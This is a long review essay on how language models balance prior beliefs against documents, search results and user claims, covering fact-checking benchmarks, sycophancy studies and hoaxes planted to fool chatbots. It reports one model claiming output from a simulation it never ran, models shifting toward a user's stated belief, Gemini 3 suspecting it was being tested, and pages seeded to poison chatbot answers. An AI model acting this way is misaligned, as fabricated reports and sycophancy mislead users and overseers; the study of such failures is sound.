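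"Rejected" here means rejected in another conversation. A model that adopts a suggestion may never have checked it, so adopting it doesn't show that the model detected the error and ignored it. In the physics and biology tasks, ten of the twelve models used a median of at most 33 of the 4,096 tokens available for working. Gemma 4 31B used more, which helped. It adopted 93% of wrong answers when it had to answer tersely, compared with 45% in the third of trials where it used the least working and 21% in the third where it used the most.

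Checking a claim may not be enough, because the result has to influence the answer. Checking the last digit exposes some arithmetic errors. For example, the last digits in 4 × 28 + 15 show that the answer must end in 7, which rules out 138 but not 137. Kawada and Kellis trained probes to read from a model's activations whether a proposed answer passed this check. The probe was right 84% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 75% for Gemma 4 E4B. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction changed Gemma's answers but had almost no effect on Llama's. Ying and colleagues' general truth direction also had little influence on a model's output.

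### Rereading ClashEval

Before anyone had measured prior weights, researchers studied these conflicts by editing documents. For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. They gave six models of that time either the correct source document or a version with an altered answer. The alterations ranged from slight to absurd. Some numbers were divided or multiplied by ten, and one comical alteration changed Miami to "Miameme".

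GPT-4o followed a wrong document 61% of the time when its own answer was right, compared with 31% for Claude Opus. Both followed a correct document about 90% of the time when their own answer was wrong. All the models adopted an altered answer less often the further it was from the truth, and less often when they had given their own answer a high probability.

For example, the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for the condition in question is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It answered 30 mg when the document gave 30 mg and 45 mg when the document gave 45 mg, but still answered 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

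Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, so it need not reflect prejudice against surprising documents. A dose of 300 mg has a much lower prior than one of 45 mg, so the same document should leave it with a lower posterior, and a model should accept it less often. The kinds of errors sources make may lower the posterior further, because a misplaced decimal point or an extra zero is a common mistake that turns 30 into 300.

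Whether the models were too sceptical or too trusting depends on how steeply adoption of the document's answer falls as the model's probability for its own answer rises. In ClashEval, adoption fell by between 1 and 4.5 percentage points for every ten-point rise, depending on the subject. That doesn't settle the question, because the prior weight is a slope in log-odds that compares the proposed answer with an alternative. Wu and colleagues used the average token probability of the model's own answer and did not measure the probability of the document's answer.

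The 61% doesn't prove gullibility either. Each numerical question had ten altered documents and one correct one, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that errors are far more common in their dataset than in ordinary use. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 47% of the questions correctly. If real reference pages are right 95% of the time, following them is an excellent policy in ordinary use, even though it fails on this test.

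The same caution applies to a remedy that Wu and colleagues tried. They took the model's answers with and without the document, ranked each answer's probability against those of other answers given under the same condition, and kept the answer that ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 75%. Its errors from following false documents fell by about two-thirds, but the rate at which it wrongly rejected correct documents rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. The method therefore helps when most documents are false, but it could reduce overall accuracy when most are true.

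An earlier experiment can be reinterpreted in a similar way. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models ignored documents in which a program had swapped one name for another. One such document placed the Washington Monument in "London, USA's capital". But the models readily accepted coherent false passages that ChatGPT had written from scratch. A garbled passage is more likely to come from a faulty source, so its likelihood ratio should be lower, and the models were right to treat the two kinds of passage differently.

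Xie and colleagues also gave models one passage that agreed with their memory and another that contradicted it. The models mostly kept their original answers, which they call confirmation bias. But a Bayesian would also keep the original answer if the two passages were equally strong, because they would cancel out and leave the prior unchanged. To show bias, an experiment would need to find models keeping their answers even when the evidence against them was stronger.

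### Updates that seem too small, too large or about right

Kawada and Kellis's models moved too far towards the evidence, but the models in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) moved too little. The researchers gave weak hints to base models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the speaker mentions preferring "social observers". The researchers used the model's text probabilities to compute how much more likely an Austen reader was than a Shakespeare reader to make that remark. They then checked whether the log-odds of "Jane Austen" rose by the corresponding amount.

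If a model followed Bayes' rule, plotting its actual changes in belief against the expected ones would give a line with a slope of one. The models in the main table had slopes between 0.30 and 0.48. They changed in the right direction 64% to 76% of the time, and larger models generally did better on both measures.

This slope measures the weight a model gives to the evidence, whereas Kawada and Kellis's measures the weight it gives to the prior, so a model could have low values of both. The kind of evidence also differs, because a model can copy a calculator's answer but has to interpret a remark about social observers.

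Part of the shortfall may come from the measurement. The probability of the remark depends on its wording as well as its meaning, which adds noise to the expected change. Because the expected change is the horizontal variable, this noise flattens the fitted line even if the model updates perfectly. Imran and colleagues report a lower slope for evidence with higher surprisal, but they don't establish why. Models may give less weight to unusual sentences, or the probabilities of those sentences may just be a noisier measure of what they imply.

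Another approach doesn't require anyone to know the right size of an update. A rational forecaster can't predict the direction of its own next change of mind, because if it expected to become more confident tomorrow it should be more confident today. Statisticians call this the martingale property:

expected change in belief, given the current belief = 0

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's initial belief predicts how that belief changes as the model reasons. The test covered forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online debating forum, and conference decisions on whether to accept papers. A second model read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at the beginning and at the end. The researchers fitted a line to the change in belief against the initial belief. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend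 to fall, which they call belief entrenchment. They found that it was widespread across models, subjects and prompts.

A positive slope can also appear without any misreading of evidence, if a model hedges at first by starting near 50% and then commits to an answer. But on the forecasting questions, more entrenchment was associated with worse Brier scores, which suggests that the models weren't just correcting excessive caution.

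In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the slope had the opposite sign. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of experiments in seven tasks, such as improving a protein or finding the best conditions for a chemical reaction. After each batch, they saw results from published data. A rational agent would have a slope of zero, but all five models had negative slopes, which means they overreacted to new results. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch as after later ones.

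Negative slopes are suspect because measurement error alone produces them. If a judge accidentally rates an initial belief too high, the belief will seem to fall later even if it hasn't changed. When such errors account for a fifth of the variation in measured initial beliefs, a perfectly rational agent gets a slope of −0.2. Akke and colleagues corrected for this error, and the overreaction remained. The same error would have pushed He and colleagues' slopes downwards, so it can't explain why those slopes were positive.

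Akke and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how much new data the models received. The entrenched models had rich background knowledge and were mostly reasoning about it, while the models in the biochemical tasks received new results at every step. Background knowledge alone can't explain the difference, however, because the models still overreacted when the prompt replaced the chemistry with an abstract puzzle about cars, animals and trees. The overreaction also fits Kawada and Kellis's finding that each new message reduces the influence of everything before it. If a model gives little weight to its prior and most to the latest text, it will look stubborn when it wrote that text itself and easily swayed when someone else did. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

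The most favourable results come from Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They invented eight classes of protein and six experiments, and told the model the prior probability of each class and the exact probability of each experimental result for each class. They then asked the model for the posterior and compared its answer with the exact one using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows quickly when the model gives little probability to a class that is likely under Bayes' rule.

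Models did badly when they had to answer immediately. Newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning switched on, the divergence from the correct posterior fell almost to zero, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as accurately as a program that applied Bayes' rule. In a harder version, the posterior had no exact formula and required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it could not run code, it sometimes reported the output of a simulation it had never run. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

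Gemma 4 31B was tested in both this study and Kawada and Kellis's, which helps to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the task. With reasoning, it applied Bayes' rule almost perfectly to invented proteins, but when it answered arithmetic problems without working through them, its prior weight was 0.61 for users and 0.42 for tools. So a low prior weight doesn't mean that a model can't use Bayes' rule. Models that don't explicitly apply the rule seem to fall back on habits from training, which developers can try to change by training on examples of correct updating.

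Whether researchers ask related questions together or separately also affects how consistent a model's probabilities are. Filbry and colleagues had models estimate the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring at least 95% with critics, and looked for contradictions that a bookmaker could exploit. For example, someone who gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative would pay 0.60 and 0.50 for bets that each return 1 if they win, spending 1.10 in total and always getting back 1. When the questions came in separate conversations, more than half the sets of answers usually contained such a contradiction. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

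Imran and colleagues, like Kawada and Kellis, measured the prior and the posterior under separate prompts, so some of the inconsistency they found may arise because the prompt for the posterior didn't include the model's stated prior. The inconsistency is still a problem, since a user who pastes in a news story hardly ever asks for the model's prior first.

Filbry and colleagues' main task also removed the hardest part of judging a strange report. It gave the model the prior and every likelihood, so the model only had to calculate. A reader of real news has to estimate these values, and if the estimates are bad, correct arithmetic will not fix the result.

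### Counting legs

Image models often make the opposite mistake, giving the usual answer when the picture shows something else. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of familiar things, adding a leg to an animal, a stripe to the Adidas logo or a row to a chessboard. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini to count the legs, stripes or rows.

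On unedited pictures, every model identified the subject and counted correctly every time. On the edited test pictures, average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of answers matched the number the subject normally has. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2%. GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later in 2025, did similarly badly. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

Expectations about the world explain only part of the 17% average. The average includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models did no better than guessing. It also includes grids that the researchers designed, in which one cell broke the pattern. The models couldn't have learned the right counts for these grids from the internet, but they still scored only 22%, and more than half of their wrong answers followed the surrounding pattern.

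The information about the legs does enter the model, since a probe on the part that processes images could count them with 95% accuracy. *CounterCount* (2026), a newer benchmark for this problem, cites several analyses suggesting that visual information is often present inside the model but weakens as the model generates its answer.

Even so, the wrong counts don't prove that models give the prior too much weight. If the probe's errors are symmetrical, its reading has a likelihood ratio of about 20. If one animal picture in 1,000 showed an extra leg, a reading of "five legs" would raise the probability of an extra leg to only about 2%, and "four" would still be the better answer. The test, like ClashEval, contains far more oddities than ordinary life does. A person gets these pictures right mainly because a careful look provides evidence with a likelihood ratio much higher than 20.

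Several results fit this account. Removing the background from the pictures raised accuracy from 17% to 38%, perhaps because it made the edited part easier to see. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% on some questions, but accuracy fell with still more reasoning. o4-mini could crop and enlarge the pictures with code, but it did so for only 30% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by two points.

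The models' answers are harder to defend when Vo and colleagues showed them examples of edited animals, such as pumas with five legs, before asking the question. Those examples should have considerably raised the prior for another extra leg, but they didn't help, and some of the reasoning models questioned whether the examples were valid.

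## Fact-checking claims that sound false and falsehoods that sound true

Unlike a model counting legs in a picture, a model checking a news report or a health claim usually has to find the evidence first. At several points, it can rely on how plausible the claim sounds instead of on evidence.

### From claim to verdict

A typical automated fact-checker picks out the claims worth checking, searches for evidence on each, labels the claim true, false or unverifiable, and writes an explanation. In *CAAFC*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) propose a version that first splits a claim into its smallest parts. "Earth is a blue, flat star" becomes three statements, and if any of them is false, so is the whole claim. The rule is logically correct, but each additional part is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If a checker recognises each true part 95% of the time and its mistakes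 are independent, a true claim with five parts passes only 77% of the time.

A claim's plausibility can affect every step of fact-checking. A checker may not search for evidence on a claim that sounds absurd, or may discount a page because its content is unexpected. If the search finds nothing, the checker has only the prior to go on. Bayes' rule requires the prior to influence the verdict. But if the prior also determines which evidence the checker looks for, or how strong that evidence seems, the checker counts the prior twice.

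A model with this habit can score well on the collections researchers use for testing, because professional fact-checkers mostly write about claims they suspect. The FACTors collection has 5,000 test claims, only 221 of them labelled true. Eldifrawi and colleagues merge its "misleading" and "partially true" labels into "false". A program that always answered "false" would then be right 93% of the time.

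One of their examples shows how models can reject a true claim even with good evidence. The claim is that the US Surgeon General had previously said masks don't protect the general public from the coronavirus, and the dataset labels it true. The search found that the Surgeon General had discouraged the public from buying and wearing masks in early 2020, and that officials later reversed this advice. Three models then classified the claim as false, and Eldifrawi and colleagues conclude that the label was out of date. But the claim is about what the Surgeon General said before the reversal, which the reversal doesn't change. The models may have judged whether masks work instead of whether the Surgeon General had said they don't.

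Eldifrawi and colleagues found 245 claims in FACTors on which all three models agreed with each other and disagreed with the label. They ran their tests both with and without such claims. Human annotators who reviewed 100 disagreements generally preferred the newer evidence, so many of the labels may well be outdated. But removing all such claims would also remove any that all three models got wrong.

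### Verdicts without evidence

FEVER, a dataset from 2018, pairs claims with passages from Wikipedia. The task is to decide whether the passage supports the claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, an early language model, to predict the answer from the claim alone. It scored 61.7%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

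The classifier had learned the annotators' writing habits. Annotators had produced false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation. In the development set, where the three labels were equally common, 90% of the claims containing "did not" were refuted. The phrase therefore raised the odds of "refuted" from 1:2 to 9:1, a likelihood ratio of 18. That is strong evidence within FEVER, but it would be useless elsewhere because it reflects how the annotators wrote. Knowledge of the world seems to have mattered less. A simpler claim-only classifier scored 57.3% with word representations learned from a large body of text and 54.1% with random ones.

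*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) repeated the comparison without the "not enough information" cases. A classifier scored 79% when given only the claim and 92% when also given the evidence.

Schuster and colleagues rebalanced part of the dataset by hand. One original claim was that Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life, and its passage placed him in a Los Angeles street gang. They wrote a new claim, that Williams moved from Cuba to California at 15, and a new passage, in which he never left Cuba. Each claim now has one passage that supports it and one that refutes it, so the claim alone gives no clue to the label. A leading system's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 58.7% on the new pairs.

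Fact-checking requires a model to recognise whether a passage supports a claim and to judge whether the claim is true. The rebalanced test measures only the first ability. One invented passage says that Aristotle never visited Athens, and a model earns credit for answering that this supports the claim "Aristotle did not visit Athens". A well-informed reader would give the same answer without believing either sentence.

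Researchers then improved the training, and *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports gains of up to 9.8 percentage points on the balanced pairs. A later dataset, VitaminC, uses nearly identical passages, some of which support a claim while others contradict it, according to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020). VitaminC also tests whether models adapt as Wikipedia changes. Schuster and colleagues give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until Simona Halep won in July 2019.

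### Confident verdicts and contrary evidence

The FEVER experiments don't show what a model believed before it read the passage. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) measure this with a test called PAVE in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They ask a model for its verdict on a claim several times without evidence, and count it as confident if it always gives the same verdict and unsure otherwise.

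They then supply evidence that conflicts with the verdict. If the model was wrong, it gets genuine evidence, and the correction rate is the share of these verdicts that it puts right. If the model was right, it gets a false passage, which GPT-4o wrote by altering the genuine one. The persistence rate is the share of right verdicts that survive. The two rates combine into a margin:

margin = correction rate + persistence rate − 1

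A model that believed every passage would have a correction rate of 100%, a persistence rate of zero and a margin of zero. A model that ignored every passage would also have a margin of zero. To score higher, a model has to respond more to genuine evidence than to false evidence.

The table covers only confident verdicts. The first three columns of figures use claims from the fact-checking collections PolitiFact, Snopes and Quantemp. The last column uses true claims about events after the models' training cutoffs, limited to claims the models initially got wrong.

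| Model | Right verdicts kept | Wrong verdicts corrected | Margin | New events accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 41% | +0.12 | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% | 0.00 | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 26% | −0.02 | 28% |
| Phi-4 | 49% | 43% | −0.08 | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 30% | −0.20 | 91% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 25% | −0.35 | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 31% | −0.39 | 95% |

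Genuine evidence corrected only 25% to 44% of the confidently wrong verdicts, compared with 27% to 67% of the unsure ones. Bayes' rule predicts a difference in this direction, because a stronger prior takes more evidence to overturn. But it doesn't explain the clearly negative margins of GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, which gave up right verdicts for false evidence about twice as often as they gave up wrong verdicts for genuine evidence.

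The quality of the passages may explain some of this. The genuine evidence included disjointed search snippets, one of which mixed fragments about the national debt under several presidents. GPT-4o wrote the false passages to contradict the originals, so they may have been clearer. In a separate test on 3,000 health claims, Phi-4 corrected 61% of its confident errors and Llama 3 8B corrected 74%, so the low rates in the table are not a fixed limit.

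A model's accuracy before seeing evidence poorly predicted how it would handle that evidence. Qwen3-32B started with 88% of its verdicts right and DeepSeek-V3 with 64%, but both fell to 45% after seeing false evidence. Mistral 7B's row deserves little weight because only 15% of its initial verdicts were right, far below the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question, and only about 6% were confident.

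Llama 3 8B was the best at accepting new events and the worst at keeping correct verdicts. Since every claim about a new event was true, a model that answered "supported" whenever it saw a passage would score very well in the last column without weighing the evidence.

The models were more confident when they correctly rejected false claims than when they correctly confirmed true ones. Of the claims that Mistral 7B judged correctly and confidently, 86% were false, and the share was at least 59% for every other model. When the models were correct but unsure, most of the claims were true (71% for GPT-4o mini). The number of false claims in the collections can't explain this difference, because both groups came from the same collections.

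None of the seven models is among today's leading models, and larger ones may do better. The 70-billion-parameter model in the Llama 3 family had a margin of 0.50.

Sun and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no retraining. They ask the model for its verdict five times with the evidence and five times without it, and record the probability p of the answer "True" each time. They then calculate how unstable each set of answers is, using the binary entropy H:

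instability = H(average p) − average H(p)

Instability is zero if p is the same every time, and it grows as the answers diverge. If evidence raises instability by more than about 0.07, the system ignores the evidence and keeps the earlier verdict. For a claim about students arrested at school, instability rose from 0.001 to 0.224 when the model read a contradictory passage, so the system discarded the passage. For a claim about jobs lost in Michigan, evidence reduced instability from 0.144 to 0.017, so the system used it.

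When half the evidence was false, this method was the most accurate of those tested for four of six models. Its accuracy ranged from 57% to 63%, a modest improvement on guessing. Answers can also be stable when the evidence is unreliable, because a well-written false passage can produce the same wrong verdict five times. The method does not use information about who published the passage.

### True claims that checkers don't confirm

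In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT 3.5 about 40 political headlines, half of them true.

| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

ChatGPT correctly labelled 90% of the false headlines but only 15% of the true ones. It labelled 65% of the true headlines and 10% of the false ones "unsure", so an "unsure" verdict had a likelihood ratio of 6.5 in favour of the headline being true. A reader who knew these rates should have found a headline more credible after an "unsure" verdict.

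The participants didn't know ChatGPT's track record. Seeing its verdicts did not make them significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by people widened the gap in belief between the two by 18 percentage points. Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when ChatGPT was unsure about them.

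A much newer system than ChatGPT 3.5 has a similar imbalance. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compares a classifier based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family with PolitiFact's verdicts. The classifier recognised 92% of the false or mostly false claims, but only 52% of the true or mostly true ones.

The harm this does depends on the share of claims that are false. About 91% of the PolitiFact claims were false or mostly false, so only 5% of the classifier's warnings were mistaken. If 90% of claims were true and the error rates stayed the same, 82% of its warnings would be mistaken. The error rate would probably be lower on everyday claims, because PolitiFact chooses statements that people have reason to question.

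A model may also doubt a claim because someone is checking it. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tested a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked words instead of going from left to right. When given altered justifications, the model correctly judged 73% of refuted claims and 17% of supported ones. It followed justifications for refuting a claim 86% of the time and justifications for supporting one 27% of the time.

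The paper attributes this partly to wording, because "hoax" is unambiguous while the meaning of "confirmed" depends on context. When the case for a claim seems weak, the model appears to rely on a prior that claims under scrutiny tend to be false. That prior is accurate on a fact-checking website, but it could mislead a user who asks about a true story because the story sounds surprising.

None of these studies selected true claims for their strangeness. They show that models can be reluctant to confirm true claims in general, but not how much worse the problem is for strange ones.

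### Fabricated claims that chatbots repeat

A false claim that closely resembles a true one can escape detection. *NumPert* (2025) alters the numbers in true claims to make them false, and finds that these are the hardest cases because models may still answer "true". Changing a figure often barely affects how plausible a sentence sounds, so a checker has to compare the figure with the evidence.

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye disease called bixonimania, supposedly linked to computer screens. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review). According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot was calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" by April. Google's Gemini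 attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched.

An eye complaint caused by screens isn't especially implausible, so it might well have passed a plausibility check. But the documents contained clear signs of a hoax. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank someone at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper contains the sentence "This entire paper is made up". That sentence is far more likely to appear in a hoax than in a genuine medical paper, so it should have lowered the probability that the disease exists. The four documents also came from one team and should have counted as one source. Some scientists cited the preprints, and their citations made the disease look better attested without adding evidence.

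Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, published a page on his personal website saying that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, citing a South Dakota contest that never happened. ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews were repeating this within 24 hours, he says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Germain is like the lottery witness who owns ticket 79. Someone inventing such a ranking to promote himself would put himself first, so his name at the top is very weak evidence that he won anything.

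Companies have the same incentive. Germain points to a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best product" questions cited a company's own page that ranked the company first.

*Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Germain's account of his hoax about journalists holding an eating contest. He says that Anthropic's Claude wasn't fooled, and that other chatbots seemed to take the story more seriously after he added "this is not satire" to the page. A hoaxer can write that as easily as an honest author, so it should have made almost no difference. ChatGPT later did better when a reporter pressed it for real information, tracing the story to "a single misleading or humorous source", according to Gizmodo's *You Can Hack ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*. It reached the right answer by examining where the claim came from, without needing to judge how likely such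 a contest was.

In a longer trial, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found both kinds of error. From February 2026, its reporters put neutrally worded questions to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims they were about to debunk. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. In most, the model accepted something fake or mislabelled, such as an AI-generated picture of a window on a Ryanair plane. But Gemini 3.1 Pro said that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated, and said so again after Full Fact had published its article.

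OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact used developer interfaces, which differ from the products most people use. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims. The trial also can't show whether chatbots generally accept false claims more often than they reject true ones, because Full Fact asked mostly about false claims.

### False claims inside a request

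Users sometimes include a false claim in a request for something other than a fact-check. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, asked several models to write a paper about a supposed discovery by LIGO, an observatory that detects gravitational waves. The prompt described a neutron star with ten times the mass of the Sun, although neutron stars can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses. Only one or two of the models detected the error. None identified a second problem, that LIGO couldn't have detected the star's companion, a black hole of 1,000 solar masses.

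The main experiment by Collins and colleagues is weaker evidence that models accept fringe physics without being told to, because the model was following instructions. They gave a customised version of ChatGPT ten papers from viXra, an archive of unorthodox research, and instructed it to treat them as authoritative. Its answers then included, for example, the claim that the fine-structure constant, a basic number in quantum physics, can be derived from the best way to pack spheres. Experts gave most of its answers on that constant zero out of ten, and gave ordinary ChatGPT between six and ten for the same questions. The experiment does show how easily someone can build a misleading chatbot.

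*When Helpfulness Backfires*, a study of medical misinformation that drew on 550 common drugs, found that models did not reliably refuse illogical requests, even when they had the knowledge to recognise the mistake. Similarly, Kawada and Kellis found that models adopted solutions to logic puzzles that they had rejected in another conversation.

A model that changes its mind after hearing a user's opinion isn't necessarily sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree, because the opinion can be evidence. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate sycophancy from reasonable updating. They ask a model how likely an outcome is, and how likely some evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't occur. They then calculate the posterior that Bayes' rule requires from these answers and compare it with the model's stated posterior. They repeat the question after adding that a named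 third person believes the outcome will occur, and again after replacing that name with "I".

The tasks were predicting how conversations would end and judging whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. All six models without special training shifted further towards an outcome when the user believed in it than when a third person did. The extra shift in log-odds ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for the smallest Llama model. If these are natural logarithms, attributing the belief to the user instead of a third person multiplied the odds by about 1.07 for Haiku and 3.2 for Llama.

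For GPT-4o mini, the third person's opinion accounted for 0.32 of the total shift of 0.40, so comparing only the answers with and without the user's opinion would have exaggerated the model's sycophancy. Even the remaining shift may be partly reasonable, since users sometimes know more about their own situation than a stranger does. But that doesn't justify a model tripling the odds because of a pronoun.

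Atwell and colleagues also report that sycophancy increases error when a model has already moved too far towards the outcome, and often reduces it when the model hasn't moved far enough. The first result is to be expected, because moving further past the correct answer must increase the error. The second matters because a sycophantic model can look more rational when its excessive trust in the user happens to offset its neglect of other evidence.

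### Moving the threshold or improving the evidence

A model that ignored priors would be easier to fool with fabricated claims, because anyone with a convincing web page could convince it of almost anything. The low prior weights that Kawada and Kellis measured are therefore a weakness when a model checks such claims.

Relying on the prior alone doesn't work either. Imagine 1,000 claims, half of them true, which a model sorts by how plausible they sound:

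| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 300 | 100 |
| Middling | 160 | 150 |
| Odd | 40 | 250 |

No plausibility threshold avoids both rejecting many true claims and accepting many false ones. A model that accepts only the plausible claims rejects 200 true claims and accepts 100 false ones. If it also accepts the moderately plausible claims, it rejects only 40 true claims but accepts 250 false ones.

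The GPT-5.4 classifier's results include a real trade-off of this kind. In another configuration, the classifier recognised 66% of the true PolitiFact claims, up from 52%, but the share of false claims it recognised fell from 92% to 91%. It recognised about 27 more true claims and missed about 29 more false ones.

Now suppose the model searches for evidence. Among true claims, whatever their plausibility, 70% have several independent sources, 25% have a single page and 5% have nothing. Among false claims, the figures are 2%, 18% and 80%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 35 for several independent sources and about 1.4 for a single page. Under Bayes' rule, a single page is enough for a plausible or middling claim, but an odd claim needs several independent sources.

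| Rule | True claims rejected | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only plausible claims | 200 | 100 |
| Accept plausible and middling claims | 40 | 250 |
| Accept any claim with at least one page | 25 | 100 |
| Weigh the evidence against the prior | 35 | 55 |

The Bayesian rule, which weighs the evidence together with the prior, accepts fewer false claims and rejects fewer true ones than either plausibility threshold. A rule that ignores the prior and accepts any claim with a page rejects slightly fewer true claims than the Bayesian rule, but accepts nearly twice as many false ones. Among the odd claims, it accepts 38 true ones and 50 false ones, so an odd claim it accepts is more likely to be false than true. The Bayesian rule accepts 28 true odd claims and 5 false ones.

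The Bayesian rule still rejects 12 odd claims that are true. Ten of them have only one supporting page each, and accepting odd claims with so little support would also mean accepting 45 false ones. If a better search found independent sources for those ten, the model could accept them without lowering its standard for the rest.

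## Real events after the end of training

A search helps only if the model runs it and then treats the results as true. When users asked about events after the training cutoff, chatbots have sometimes failed to search and sometimes rejected the results. At other times they have reported real news correctly but treated it as fiction.

### Three encounters with recent news

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got early access to Google's Gemini 3 and couldn't convince it that the year was 2025. In his account, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, he showed the model articles and images, and it dismissed them all as fakes he had made with generative AI. It listed supposed giveaways in real Wikipedia entries and in thumbnails from Google Image Search. Karpathy later realised he hadn't turned on the search tool. Once he did, the model searched the internet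 and conceded that he was right. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model apologised and that its training data ran only through 2024. Karpathy thinks he had an early version with an outdated system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before every conversation and often include the date.

Hours after Nicolás Maduro was captured, ChatGPT denied that it had happened and explained why the user might be confused. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes the response, which attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, also denied the capture. According to CJR, its response to Wired was that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation or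 hypothetical scenarios. Marcus notes that Claude and Google did not make the same mistake.

In February 2026 a user asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense. The model correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but the visible summary of its reasoning showed that it had suspected the search results were satire or alternate history, because they were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president. When the user asked about a podcast episode that Vance had hosted from the White House, the model concluded that the results were almost certainly simulated and that someone was testing how it handled news from the future, and it planned to answer as though the results were real.

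### Not searching, disbelieving and playing along

ChatGPT probably got the Maduro question wrong because it didn't search. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which wrote the CJR article, asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the training cutoff alone can't explain the first answer. CJR concludes that the system is inconsistent about when to search.

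Another possible explanation is that search engines had too little coverage in the first hours, but that should have affected Claude and Google too. One answer on each date isn't enough to show how often ChatGPT skips a necessary search.

Companies don't disclose how their systems decide whether to search. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore spent less computing power on it. CJR reports that something about the wording or context triggered the flag, but doesn't say what it was. If the question's strangeness triggered it, the low prior counted against the claim and also kept the system from looking for evidence.

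Karpathy's model rejected evidence that he gave it, not evidence from a search, but some users have also seen Gemini doubt search results. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* cites a user who found that the model questioned whether it was November 2025 in a substantial fraction of sessions with Cursor, a coding tool, sometimes even after searching the web. Several of the models that Sun and colleagues tested also kept rejecting true claims about recent events after seeing evidence for them.

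A model that treats news as fiction can still give the right answer, so the user may never notice. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair describes asking Gemini 3 to edit an issue of her nonfiction newsletter about AI. In its reasoning, the model described the contents as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date" and doubted that GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August, existed. The edits it returned gave no hint of this.

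Treating the newsletter as fiction may still have affected the edits. Gemini's reasoning refers to checking the text for flow, clarity and internal consistency. Those are sensible checks for a story, but a newsletter's editor also needs to check whether its claims are true.

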